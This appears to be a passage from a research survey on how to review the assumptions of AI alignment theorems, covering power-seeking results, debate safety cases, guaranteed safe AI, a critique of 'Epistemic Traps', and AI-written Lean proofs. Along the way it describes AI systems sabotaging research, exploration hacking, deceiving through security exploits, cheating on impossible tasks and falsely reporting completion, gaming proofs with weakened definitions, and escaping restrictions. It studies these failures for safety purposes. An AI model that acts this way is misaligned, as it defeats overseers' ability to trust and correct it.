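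Nine hits and two false alarms sounds like a good record, but the checklist has an unfair advantage, since its questions come from these same disputes. A fairer checklist would contain only the kinds of assumption that somebody in the table had already challenged when each paper appeared. It would have flagged five of the thirteen:

- the prior in the off-switch game, because of Leike and Hutter's result the year before (a hit);
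- perfect play in debate, because of the 2017 work on human error in the off-switch game (a hit);
- the optimal agent in the power-seeking theorems, for the same reason (a false alarm);
- full observability in the world-model theorem, because of Garber and colleagues (a false alarm);
- the random choice of goals in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, because of Ngo's objections (undecided).

This checklist would have missed seven of the nine hits. That count probably understates what researchers could have predicted, because they also knew about limited rationality and irreversible mistakes from other fields.

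Neither count shows how often a flagged assumption turns out to matter. The table has only thirteen rows, several concern the same theorem, and all are there because somebody disputed the result. Critics have little reason to write about a false assumption that does no harm, so the table probably leaves out most false alarms.

The checklist would flag the power-seeking paper on seven of its eight questions, all except the one about recoverable environments. Four of those flags would be false alarms for the count itself, because Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require an optimal agent, unlimited computing power, correct beliefs or full observability, as long as the agent is retargetable. Critics still dispute what the count implies about real agents, and nobody listed in the table tested the other two assumptions, that the agent is separate from its environment and that the list of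 actions is complete.

Convergence results may not even require Markov decision processes. Those in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* use abstract decision theory instead, and Tarsney meant them to be more general than the theorems from reinforcement learning.

### Errors outside the checklist

Some errors would escape the checklist because they don't come from a false assumption. Thorstad objects that the power-seeking theorems support a different step of the argument for catastrophe than the one in dispute. The disputed step is the claim that AI systems are likely to pursue some goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the theorems are most naturally evidence for a later step, that a system already pursuing such a goal would resist being switched off.

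The step from the theorems to the larger argument relies on a claim that Turner and colleagues label a conjecture, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad's objection would stand even if every assumption in the theorems were true. A reader has to compare the theorems with the larger argument that cites them to notice the problem.

The checklist would also have missed that the switch-access term in Nayebi's corrigibility theorem was always zero, and that the definition of stability in the early preprint on prover-estimator debate was faulty. In both cases the formula was wrong, and asking what kind of assumption was being made would not have revealed the error.

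### Why flagging is easier than judging

Anyone who knows the real system can list some of a model's false assumptions, but finding out which of them the conclusion depends on can require new mathematics, even for the person who proved the theorem.

Turner's early results assumed that each state's reward was an independent draw from the same distribution. Real goals aren't like that, so any checklist would have flagged the assumption. Turner searched on and off for half a year for a way to remove it, and part of him saw no way to do it. The solution was a relabeling of states that he had already used in the original proof. It turns any reward function that favors fewer options into one that favors more, regardless of where the function came from. The conclusion changed slightly, from a probability to a claim about most rearrangements of a reward function, but the main result didn't depend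 on the suspicious assumption.

Other assumptions can be relaxed only partly. One objection was that people are more likely to give an AI system a simple goal than a complicated one. Turner responded with a theorem about priors that favor reward functions with short programs. Relabeling the states makes a program only a little longer, so the power-seeking goals produced by relabeling can't be vastly less likely than the original goals. But if relabeling adds 10 bits, the theorem guarantees them only about a thousandth of the original goals' probability. Turner thought the true fraction was much larger, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

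In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner also proved that if an action leads to more power for an optimal agent, it does so for a nearly optimal one. How close to optimal the agent must be depends on the gap in power between the two options. Suppose one state has power of 2/3 and another 1/2. If imperfect choices can lower either figure by at most 0.1, the first state still has more power. If they can lower it by 0.2, the order may reverse. Turner acknowledged that the permitted error might be extremely small, in which case we could infer little about trained agents from the theorem.

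The choice of states is harder to judge. A critic pointed out that adding a log of the agent's past actions to each state can turn the environment into a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. All states then have equal power, even though the agent's options have not changed. Turner once accepted that the theorems depended on such subjective choices, but in *MDPs are not subjective* he argues that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the model. This argument works for a program that plays Pac-Man from a defined set of game states, but it is less helpful for a trained network, because it is hard to tell what the network treats as a state.

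An assumption can also be harmless for one conclusion and essential to another. A reviewer who flagged the completeness axiom would have been wrong to think that utility functions depend on it, since Aumann recovered them without it. The reviewer would have been right to doubt that agents with incomplete preferences must be exploitable, since Thornley's agent has such preferences and avoids exploitation.

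### Would an informative model be too complex to analyze?

One could ask what a useful model has to contain before building it, instead of looking for bad assumptions once it is finished. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, try this for the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimization, so it doesn't predict that any real system will cause extinction.

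They explain their method with a rocket. Alice has pointed it straight at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket gets there. To help settle this, a model must represent the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time, though it doesn't have to be accurate. Alice and Bob can immediately reject any model with a stationary Moon.

Kovarik and colleagues then take a four-step argument for extinction and ask what a model would need in order to test each step.

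| Step in the argument | What the model needs | An example without it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms | Such concepts can't be basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions labeled "help" and "harm" |
| An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its environment for resources | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | An online conference venue whose parts are inert |
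| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction | A racing game in which only a boat can crash |
| A powerful enough agent can get around any restriction | At least one of: other agents that respond flexibly; the ability to copy itself; restrictions that exist inside the environment; dynamics unknown to the designer | A model of Earth built in the game Minecraft |

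To illustrate the last step, they imagine people telling a powerful robot to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade somebody to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or find a trick that nobody had foreseen.

Two more conditions apply whatever the argument is. First, somebody must have chosen the model because it describes its subject reasonably accurately. The rules of chess are a good model of a chess game but not of a war between medieval kingdoms. Second, for rigorous theory, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies in the model and prove that they are nearly optimal, as is possible for simple Markov decision processes and some kinds of poker.

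Every feature in the table makes a model harder to solve, and nobody can solve the real world, which has all of them. The off-switch game is easy to solve, but it represents what the human wants by a single number, *U*, which is close to labeling actions "help" and "harm". Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model with all the necessary features may be too complex for rigorous analysis. Researchers could turn to experiments, but informative ones might require increasingly powerful AI, which would increase the risk if it exists. Current scientific methods could therefore fail to detect a real danger.

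Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't prove that every suitable model is intractable. They also examine only one argument for extinction, although they expect similar conditions to apply to others. A model can meet the conditions and still be uninformative. In the rocket example, a model could include the Moon's motion but leave out its diameter, which affects whether the rocket hits it.

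They also allow that researchers might split the question into parts that simpler models can handle. This would be more useful for testing the argument than the pessimistic conclusion suggests. The argument needs all four steps, so refuting one step in a simple model would defeat it, even if that model lacked the features required for the other three. The hypothesis could still be true for some other reason. Supporting the argument is harder, because results from four separate models might not all be true in the same world.

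The requirement to find nearly optimal strategies may also be too strict. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem describes what most settings of an agent would lead to, even when nobody can compute what the agent would do under any particular setting. Nobody has to solve Pac-Man for every reward function to prove that most of them favor avoiding the ghost. Such a theorem is rigorous, and it bears on the step about disrupting the environment for resources. Yet Pac-Man contains nothing that represents human extinction, so anyone who used the conditions as a checklist for whole models would reject the theorem.

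## Which review practices would catch these errors?

Reviewers who used Kovarik and colleagues' conditions as a checklist for whole models would have rejected a useful theorem. They can avoid this by testing a result's assumptions separately, and the disputes described so far suggest five ways to do it. Nobody seems to have compared these practices with ordinary peer review in a controlled trial. The evidence for them is mostly individual cases in which someone used one and found a problem.

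### Listing assumptions and breaking them

The easiest practice is to make a numbered list of every assumption, including those that appear only in definitions. The reviewer marks each one as true of the real system, approximately true, or unknown. Krakovna and Kramar's published list left out two assumptions that their proof relied on, optimal choice and a shutdown reward collected only once. A second reader who wrote down what each line of the proof used would have found both. The work takes a careful reading and some knowledge of the real system. But a list alone resolves little. In seven of the thirteen disputes in the earlier table, the paper had already warned about the assumption.

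The next step is to drop each assumption in turn and look for a counterexample. Critics used counterexamples in eight of the thirteen disputes, the best record of any practice here, but the table omits critics who looked for one and failed. A similar search for bugs in verified programs took Fonseca and colleagues months. In a small model, a counterexample may need only arithmetic, as with Carey's robot and its sign error. Showing that a conclusion holds without an assumption is usually harder, as Turner found.

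Dropping one assumption at a time can miss errors that involve two. In the off-switch game, for example, leaving out the robot's ability to talk to the human matters only if the human also makes mistakes. A theorem with ten assumptions has 45 pairs, so a reviewer has to guess which are worth trying.

A reviewer can also describe the same situation differently and see whether the conclusion changes. Thorstad's Dreamland did this to the power-seeking theorems by splitting shutdown into many harmless states. The test takes minutes on a small example, but it produces false alarms. Almost any conclusion changes under a strange enough description, such as one that adds a log of past actions to every state, so the reviewer has to argue that the new description is as good as the old one.

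### Small experiments and a second reader

Reviewers can't tell by reading a paper whether its assumptions about people or trained networks hold. They need an experiment that violates one assumption and keeps the others. OpenAI did this in its physics debates by replacing ideal debaters with human ones, which required a team, paid contractors and repeated changes to the rules.

Simulations take much less work, but a simulation that shares all the model's assumptions tests only the algebra. Even one made-up case can expose a bad definition. For example, Nayebi's original definition of a working switch would have failed a test in which somebody cuts the wire. Such tests are worth running even on computer-checked theorems, since a proof checker will accept a definition that measures nothing.

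The fifth practice is to have a separate reviewer compare the abstract and conclusion with the theorem, without having to follow the proof. Such a reviewer would have questioned the first abstract of Nayebi's corrigibility paper months before Nayebi narrowed its claims himself. The practice requires one more reviewer, and it can't stop other people from dropping a theorem's conditions when they cite it.

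### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries keep assumptions, evidence and doubts together in a *safety case*, a step-by-step argument that people can safely use a system in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The system works in a datacenter with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and send back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacenter.

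The company trains the system to be honest through debate. The argument for safety rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small after deployment, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

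A safety case breaks each claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. It must also record and answer each *defeater*, a possible fact that would undermine the evidence. The claim that realistic training can find good play rests on evidence that computers can quickly solve a related class of games. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak because it covers games small enough to write out in a table, and debate is not one of them. Another defeater is that a debater might use the same term in two senses in different parts of an argument. A dishonest human debater did this with the iceberg, and prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent it.

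Buhl and colleagues leave a box blank where they have no evidence. One blank box is for stability, the condition the prover-estimator theorem depends on. Another is for the claim that the main obstacle to good play is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

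This layout also helps readers find gaps that the sketch doesn't record. Part of the fourth claim is that sabotage requires a certain number of bad actions and the system's error rate is too low for that many to occur in one run. Buhl and colleagues call this step straightforward. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 0.1% of all actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, ten or more will occur in about one run in nine million. But a system that behaves perfectly in 90% of runs and takes ten bad actions in each of the others has the same error rate, and it sabotages one run in ten. Continued training would discourage this only if debate caught the bad actions, but the errors at issue in the sketch are the ones debate misses. The argument therefore needs a limit on how errors cluster as well as on their average rate.

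*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have mostly presented safety cases as justifications that come after development. In the engineering practice they borrow from, a safety case is supposed to help engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Applying that practice to a theorem would mean starting the list of assumptions before the proof.

### Checking the model while the system runs

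A safety case can rely on assumptions that later become false. A *runtime monitor* checks whether the model still fits while the system is operating. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for machines such as cars and robots, starts from a model in which engineers have proved that the machine is safe, and derives a test from it. The test checks whether the model allows each new sensor reading, given the previous reading and the machine's action. As long as the readings pass, the proof covers what the machine has done so far. If one fails, the machine switches to a fallback, such as braking.

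Suppose a proof about the lawnmower assumes it never slides more than 10 cm on wet grass. If a monitor detects a 15 cm slide, that assumption has failed, and the mower can stop while it is still a safe distance from the ditch. A monitor that tracked packet numbers could also have caught the duplicate packet in Chapar.

Probabilities are harder to monitor. If the model gives a 1% chance of ending in the ditch and the true figure is 14%, no single trip contradicts the model. The first ten trips have a 22% chance of all going well. Trips that end in the ditch are the evidence of the error, and if nobody can lift the mower out, there will be at most one.

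Alignment theorems pose a further problem, because nobody has a sensor that detects whether a network pursues a fixed goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that software can formally analyze, so that the agents can detect and correct departures from their specification. The paper cites early results, including methods for measuring how much a learned model loses by simplifying, but presents the complete system as a vision.

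### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want every safety proof to come with an explicit model that others can inspect. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The world model doesn't have to be complete, and it can include uncertainties that nobody knows how to assign a probability.

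*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense by proponents, names Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and an essay by Andrew Dickson as the most substantive critiques. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, and the verification didn't address the rest.

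Dickson thinks the gap is even wider for the threats that proponents most want to rule out. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce a dangerous virus would require a world model that predicts what a new virus does to a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. Scientists also couldn't measure a body in enough detail to start such a simulation. Somebody who received a valid proof would still have to confirm that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes.

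Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had misdescribed the goal as a failure rate of zero, since the specification can instead limit the probability of harm. The correction is fair, but the limit is only as reliable as the world model it comes from, so the objection about viruses still stands. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, replied that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify whatever already exists. He said he focused on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secret keys. This is a more credible target, because the specification mostly concerns the device itself and not everything it might do to the world.

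Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can build a useful *overapproximation*, a model that allows everything the real system could do and possibly more. A proof about such a model also holds for the real system, even though the model is inexact. If the short cut across a lawn fails 30% of the time, a model that lets it fail between 11% and 100% of the time is an overapproximation, and the long way is still the better route at every rate in that range. A model that also let the long way fail at any rate would still cover the real lawn, but it would be too loose to prove anything useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build an overapproximation of human psychology, which a proof would need to rule out manipulation. The proponents' case is weakest for human psychology and strongest for closed systems with few parts.

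Proponents also plan to use runtime monitors, which can test whether the world model still fits. A critic in the same discussion called this an excellent idea but went too far in saying it would be pointless if proponents really had a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model.

### A full review of "Epistemic Traps"

Xu, Qu and colleagues object in *Epistemic Traps* (2026) that a policy can pass such a verifier and still be catastrophic if the model is wrong. Their own theorems have not come up in the earlier disputes, so they are a reasonable test of the five practices. The following review and its verdict are this reference's own.

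The paper tries to explain why chatbots keep flattering users, making things up and deceiving people despite training against it. In the main model, a single agent in a stationary environment repeatedly chooses between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting the mistake. Agreeing earns a reward with probability *A*, and correcting earns one with probability *C*. The agent wants reward but can't think of *A* and *C* as separate numbers. It believes that agreeing succeeds with some probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, and it settles on the value that best fits its experience:

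θ = (share of answers that agree) × *A* + (share that correct) × (1 − *C*).

The agent agrees if θ is above 1/2 and corrects if θ is below 1/2. Suppose agreeing succeeds with probability *A* = 0.6 and correcting succeeds with probability *C* = 0.9. An agent that always agrees succeeds 60% of the time, infers that correcting would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behavior the agent's beliefs can justify in the long run if and only if *C* > 1/2 > *A*. An agent that knew both probabilities would be honest whenever *C* > *A*.

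A list of the assumptions looks like this:

| Assumption | Is it true of a trained chatbot? | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent aims at reward | Unknown | The theorem doesn't apply |
| It ties the two success rates together | Unknown | The result changes, as explained below |
| It always gives the answer it thinks best | Approximately | The result mostly survives |
| Users' reactions never change | Approximately | If users tire of flattery and *A* falls to 0.4, the agent starts correcting them |
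| It can only agree or correct | Approximately | The theorem doesn't cover an answer that does some of each |

The second assumption matters most because Xu and colleagues attribute the flattery to it. They compare their agent with one that already knows *A* and *C*. A fairer comparison is with an agent that can represent the two separately but still has to learn them. Suppose *A* is 0.1 and *C* is 0.9, where the theorem guarantees that their agent is honest. If the new agent starts out convinced that correcting succeeds only 5% of the time, it will always agree, so it will never find out that it is wrong. This is an equilibrium under the paper's own definition. An agent with no built-in error can therefore get stuck agreeing in a case where the flawed agent is honest.

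If both agents occasionally try the other answer, the paper's contrast returns. Suppose they do so 5% of the time, with *A* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.9. The agent with separate estimates learns that correcting works better and switches. The flawed agent reaches θ = 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575 and keeps agreeing. It would have to correct users more than 20% of the time before it switched. The result about flattery therefore still holds under a small departure from optimal choice, which a checklist would have flagged.

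Describing the same feedback differently changes the prediction. Suppose that when the agent corrects users, 40% approve, 10% disapprove and 50% don't react. When it agrees with them, 30% approve, 20% disapprove and 50% don't react. If silence counts as failure, *C* is 0.4 and *A* is 0.3, and the theorem predicts that the agent will alternate between the two answers. If silence counts as success, the values are 0.9 and 0.8, and the agent can get stuck on either answer. Correcting has a ten-point lead in both cases, so an agent that knew the probabilities would always be honest. The change in prediction could be a real effect of how designers score silence or an artifact of the model.

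Xu and colleagues tested six language models without training them. Each model played 50 rounds and could see the results of the last ten. The models were mostly honest when only correcting was well rewarded, and they switched most often when neither answer was. But a simpler rule that requires no beliefs about the world, repeating an answer that earned a reward and otherwise switching, predicts much the same pattern. This rule switches in 90% of rounds if both answers succeed 10% of the time, and in 10% of rounds if both succeed 90% of the time. A better experiment would ask the models how often they expect each answer to succeed, because the theory predicts that the two figures will add up to 100%.

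In the paper's second experiment, on deception, an agent can exploit a security flaw, which earns 100 if it goes undetected and −100 if it is caught, or report the flaw and earn 10. Reporting is better when the risk of getting caught is above 45%. A theorem shows that an agent that considers only lower risks possible will always deceive, whatever it experiences. To test this, Xu and colleagues told the models that they put the risk below 10% and "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The models kept exploiting the flaw even when they were certain to get caught. This shows that the models followed the prompt, which supplied the assumption that needed testing.

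A reader who compared the prose with the theorems would object to the paper's highlights, which attribute deception to the agent's beliefs "rather than the magnitude of objective penalties or external risks". The 45% threshold depends on the payoffs, since it equals (100 − 10)/(100 + 100). If the penalty is 2,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 4%. An agent that considers only risks between 5% and 10% possible always deceives under the smaller penalty and never does under the larger one.

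The second claim is that deception can persist when the agent can imagine risks on both sides of the threshold and the true risk is above it. The paper shows that the agent's beliefs could justify deceiving, and it cites a theorem that whatever a Bayesian learner keeps doing must be justifiable in this sense. It doesn't follow that a Bayesian learner can keep doing anything justifiable. One that gives some weight to every risk in its range would learn from repeated deception that the risk is too high and would stop, though it could do serious damage first.

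The main derivations are correct, and the result about flattery is a plausible hypothesis for agents that tie the two success rates together, but the evidence doesn't establish that language models do this. The theorems also don't support the paper's broader advice to shift effort from designing rewards to designing beliefs, because in both models changing the rewards can be enough to make the agent honest.

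## What changes when AI systems write the proofs?

Computers are now taking over the derivation of theorems, with AI systems writing proofs and other software checking them. But most disputes about alignment theorems were about other parts of the work. Somebody still has to decide whether a theorem matches what its author meant and whether its model describes a real system.

### What a proof assistant checks

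A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks mathematical arguments in a formal language. The author writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean breaks the proof into basic logical steps, and its kernel confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean flags the proof as incomplete. If the proof contains no "sorry" and the kernel accepts it, the statement follows from the definitions, barring a rare fault in the kernel.

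Lean can't check whether the definitions mean what the author intended. Suppose somebody formalizes the lawnmower theorem and mistakenly defines a safe trip as one that ends at the Dock or in the Ditch. Every trip ends in one or the other, so Lean will accept a very short proof that every policy is safe.

Familiar symbols can also mislead. Lean's mathematical library gives 1/0 the value 0, so that every division has an answer. The statement "1/*n* is greater than 0 for every natural number *n*" is therefore false in Lean unless it excludes *n* = 0.

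The mathematician Boris Alexeev writes in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that he found many such misformalizations, more than he had expected, when he used AI to formalize solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. The formal version of Problem 480, for example, required *m* ≠ 0 where it should have required *n* ≠ 0. Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, exposed the mistake by finding a counterexample that depended on it. Problem 56 lacked a condition that mathematicians had more or less taken for granted. Without that condition, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters as small as 2, whereas the one that people had found in 1994 has a parameter equal to 212.

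### Erdős Problem 124

One night in November 2025, Alexeev left Aristotle running on several open problems. By morning it had proved Problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections from 1997.

The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers *d*, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked, in two versions, whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now states the two versions separately.

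| | The 1997 version | The 1996 version |
|---|---|---|
| Powers allowed for each base *d* | 1, *d*, *d*², … | *d*^*k*, *d*^(*k*+1), …, for any *k* of at least 1 |
| Extra condition on the bases | None | No factor common to all of them |
| Powers of 3, 4 and 7, with *k* = 1 in the 1996 version | 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, … | 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, … |
| Status in late 2025 | Solved by Aristotle | Apparently open |

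The 1997 version is much easier because it allows the number 1. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a comment by the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that the 1997 version follows from a result called Brown's criterion. Under this criterion, if the allowed powers are listed in increasing order and each is at most 1 more than the total of those before it, every whole number is a sum of powers from the list.

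To see that the list passes, take any entry *x*. For each base *d*, the powers smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Since the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, these sums total at least *x* − 1, as the criterion requires. In the 1996 version with bases 3, 4 and 7 and *k* = 1, the same calculation guarantees only *x* − 4, so this proof fails.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users on Zulip, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was right before everyone got too excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that the AI system Aristotle had correctly proved the easier of two versions of the problem, which Erdős had asked in at least one source. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the harder version, but called this pure speculation.

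If Bloom's guess is right, the problem was misstated in ordinary mathematical English in 1997, 28 years before Aristotle's proof. Comparing the Lean statement with that text would not have revealed the error, because the two agreed. A reader had to know what Erdős meant to ask, and the 1996 paper was good evidence of that. Alignment theorems rarely have an earlier, more careful statement to compare them with.

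### Hundreds of manuscripts

In 2022, Bloom and Bhavik Mehta took about six months to formalize Bloom's solution to another Erdős problem. By the end of 2025, Aristotle could often do such work in hours. In January 2026, a combination of Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro resolved Problem 728. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own. The system produced a Lean proof, which Sothanaphan then translated into ordinary mathematics so more people could read it.

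In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, according to Quartz (2026). thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for an existing model. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026).

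On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation. A referee who read one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to read them all.

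The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. Lean would have caught the sign error, so formalizing the rest would remove most errors of that kind. But formalization would not show that each formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. Many of the results also lack independent verification.

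Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids the refereeing problem by stating 68 difficult Erdős problems in Lean and accepting only complete Lean proofs or disproofs. Its scores therefore depend on all 68 statements being correct, since a mistake like the one in Problem 480 could make a hard problem easy.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some researchers hope that AI systems will also automate alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to sabotage the work. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, and its authors include Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate.

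They separate *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. People judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture shows a bus, but are systematically wrong about others. Alignment research involves many of these harder tasks, because nobody can safely test a powerful system in a situation where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to study something else, such as the system's answers in an honesty test, and judge what that implies about the system. For an alignment theorem, the proof step is crisp and much of the modeling step is fuzzy.

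Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find than errors in human research:

- Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model under test what the test is for.
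- Systems with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.
- They can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and may overlook connections between results.
- Their arguments may depend on ideas that people can't follow.

A proof assistant deals with several of these problems for derivations. Lean is unaffected by persuasive writing and can check a proof that no person understands. But an AI system that also writes the definitions can make a theorem easier to prove by choosing definitions that weaken it, and training that rewards accepted proofs would reward this. When mathematicians used AI to prove part of Erdős Problem 367, Alexeev wrote the final Lean statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

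The five reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors reviewers miss. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. These results show that AI systems misreport their work when a task is too hard. They are weaker evidence about hidden errors, since Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

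### Ten papers with the same assumption

Even research without errors can mislead people who combine it badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, meaning it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, a flaw in that theory could make all their conclusions wrong.

Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. Ten independent results would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after seeing the results, there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and the papers provide no evidence about scheming. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is 50 times as high.

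Theorems are especially prone to this, because researchers often prove many results about one model. Ten theorems about agents that maximize reward in a Markov decision process provide no more evidence that trained systems maximize reward than one theorem does. Even if Lean accepted all ten, a reader who counted them as separate reasons for confidence would be overconfident.

Bowkis and colleagues say that debate in its existing form doesn't solve the problem. Debate breaks a claim into parts that combine by simple deduction, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. They suggest mapping these dependencies with methods from forecasting and safety cases, but some dependencies will be unknown.

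### Objections to the paper

In an online discussion, one reader argued that the paper exaggerates the danger of overconfidence, because people know that AI-written research contains mistakes and will discount it. On this view, millions of AI-written papers might change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort. The argument is strongest when reviewers know roughly how unreliable the work is, and weaker when a theorem has been checked in Lean, because the checked proof may give readers confidence in a model that nobody has checked.

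An engineer who tests physical AI systems thought that part of the supposedly fuzzy work was measurable. Engineers can list the situations that matter, record which ones their tests have covered, and keep looking for situations missing from the list. The engineer conceded that this doesn't help with correlated evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

Another reader said that many people hope AI systems will build a theory of alignment from the ground up, not just assess the next model, and that the paper's criticisms might not apply to such a theory. A new theory would help if it had better concepts. But it would also have new definitions, and people would have to judge whether those definitions described real systems.

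In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is fairly optimistic about evaluating experimental alignment research, because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is more concerned about research that people can't test by experiment or check by formal methods. When a theorem is about a system that doesn't exist yet, the modeling step belongs in this category.

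### What cheap proofs can and can't do

Suppose researchers spend two months on a model and six on a proof, so the model takes a quarter of the time. If an AI system cuts the proof to a day, the model takes about 98% of the time. The project finishes almost four times as fast, but speeding up the proof further would save almost no time.

This assumes that AI does nothing to improve the model, which is too pessimistic. Aristotle found the errors in Problems 480 and 56 by refuting the formal statements. Counterexamples from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, have often led people to reword a problem. AI systems can find difficult counterexamples as well as trivial ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased AI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026.

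The same ability could make alignment theorems much easier to review. For a theorem with ten assumptions, a reviewer could ask an AI system to look for a counterexample after removing each assumption, and then each of the 45 pairs. At three hours per search, all 55 searches would take 165 hours, or a few hours if they ran in parallel. A reviewer could also ask the system to prove statements that should be false, such as that a safety measure never changes. Nayebi's original switch-access term would have failed that test because it was always zero.

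AI systems might also show that a suspicious assumption is harmless. If an AI system could do in an afternoon the kind of work that took Turner half a year on his power-seeking results, researchers could learn much sooner which assumptions a conclusion depends on. A search that found neither a proof nor a counterexample would still leave the question open.

AI systems' successes with proofs so far are in pure mathematics, where the definitions determine the answer. A similar search can show that a theorem about shutdown fails if the agent is slightly irrational or has a wrong prior, but not whether a trained network is that irrational or has a prior at all. AI agents can help run experiments to test this, but people still have to judge how far the results apply to a more capable system, which is again a fuzzy task.

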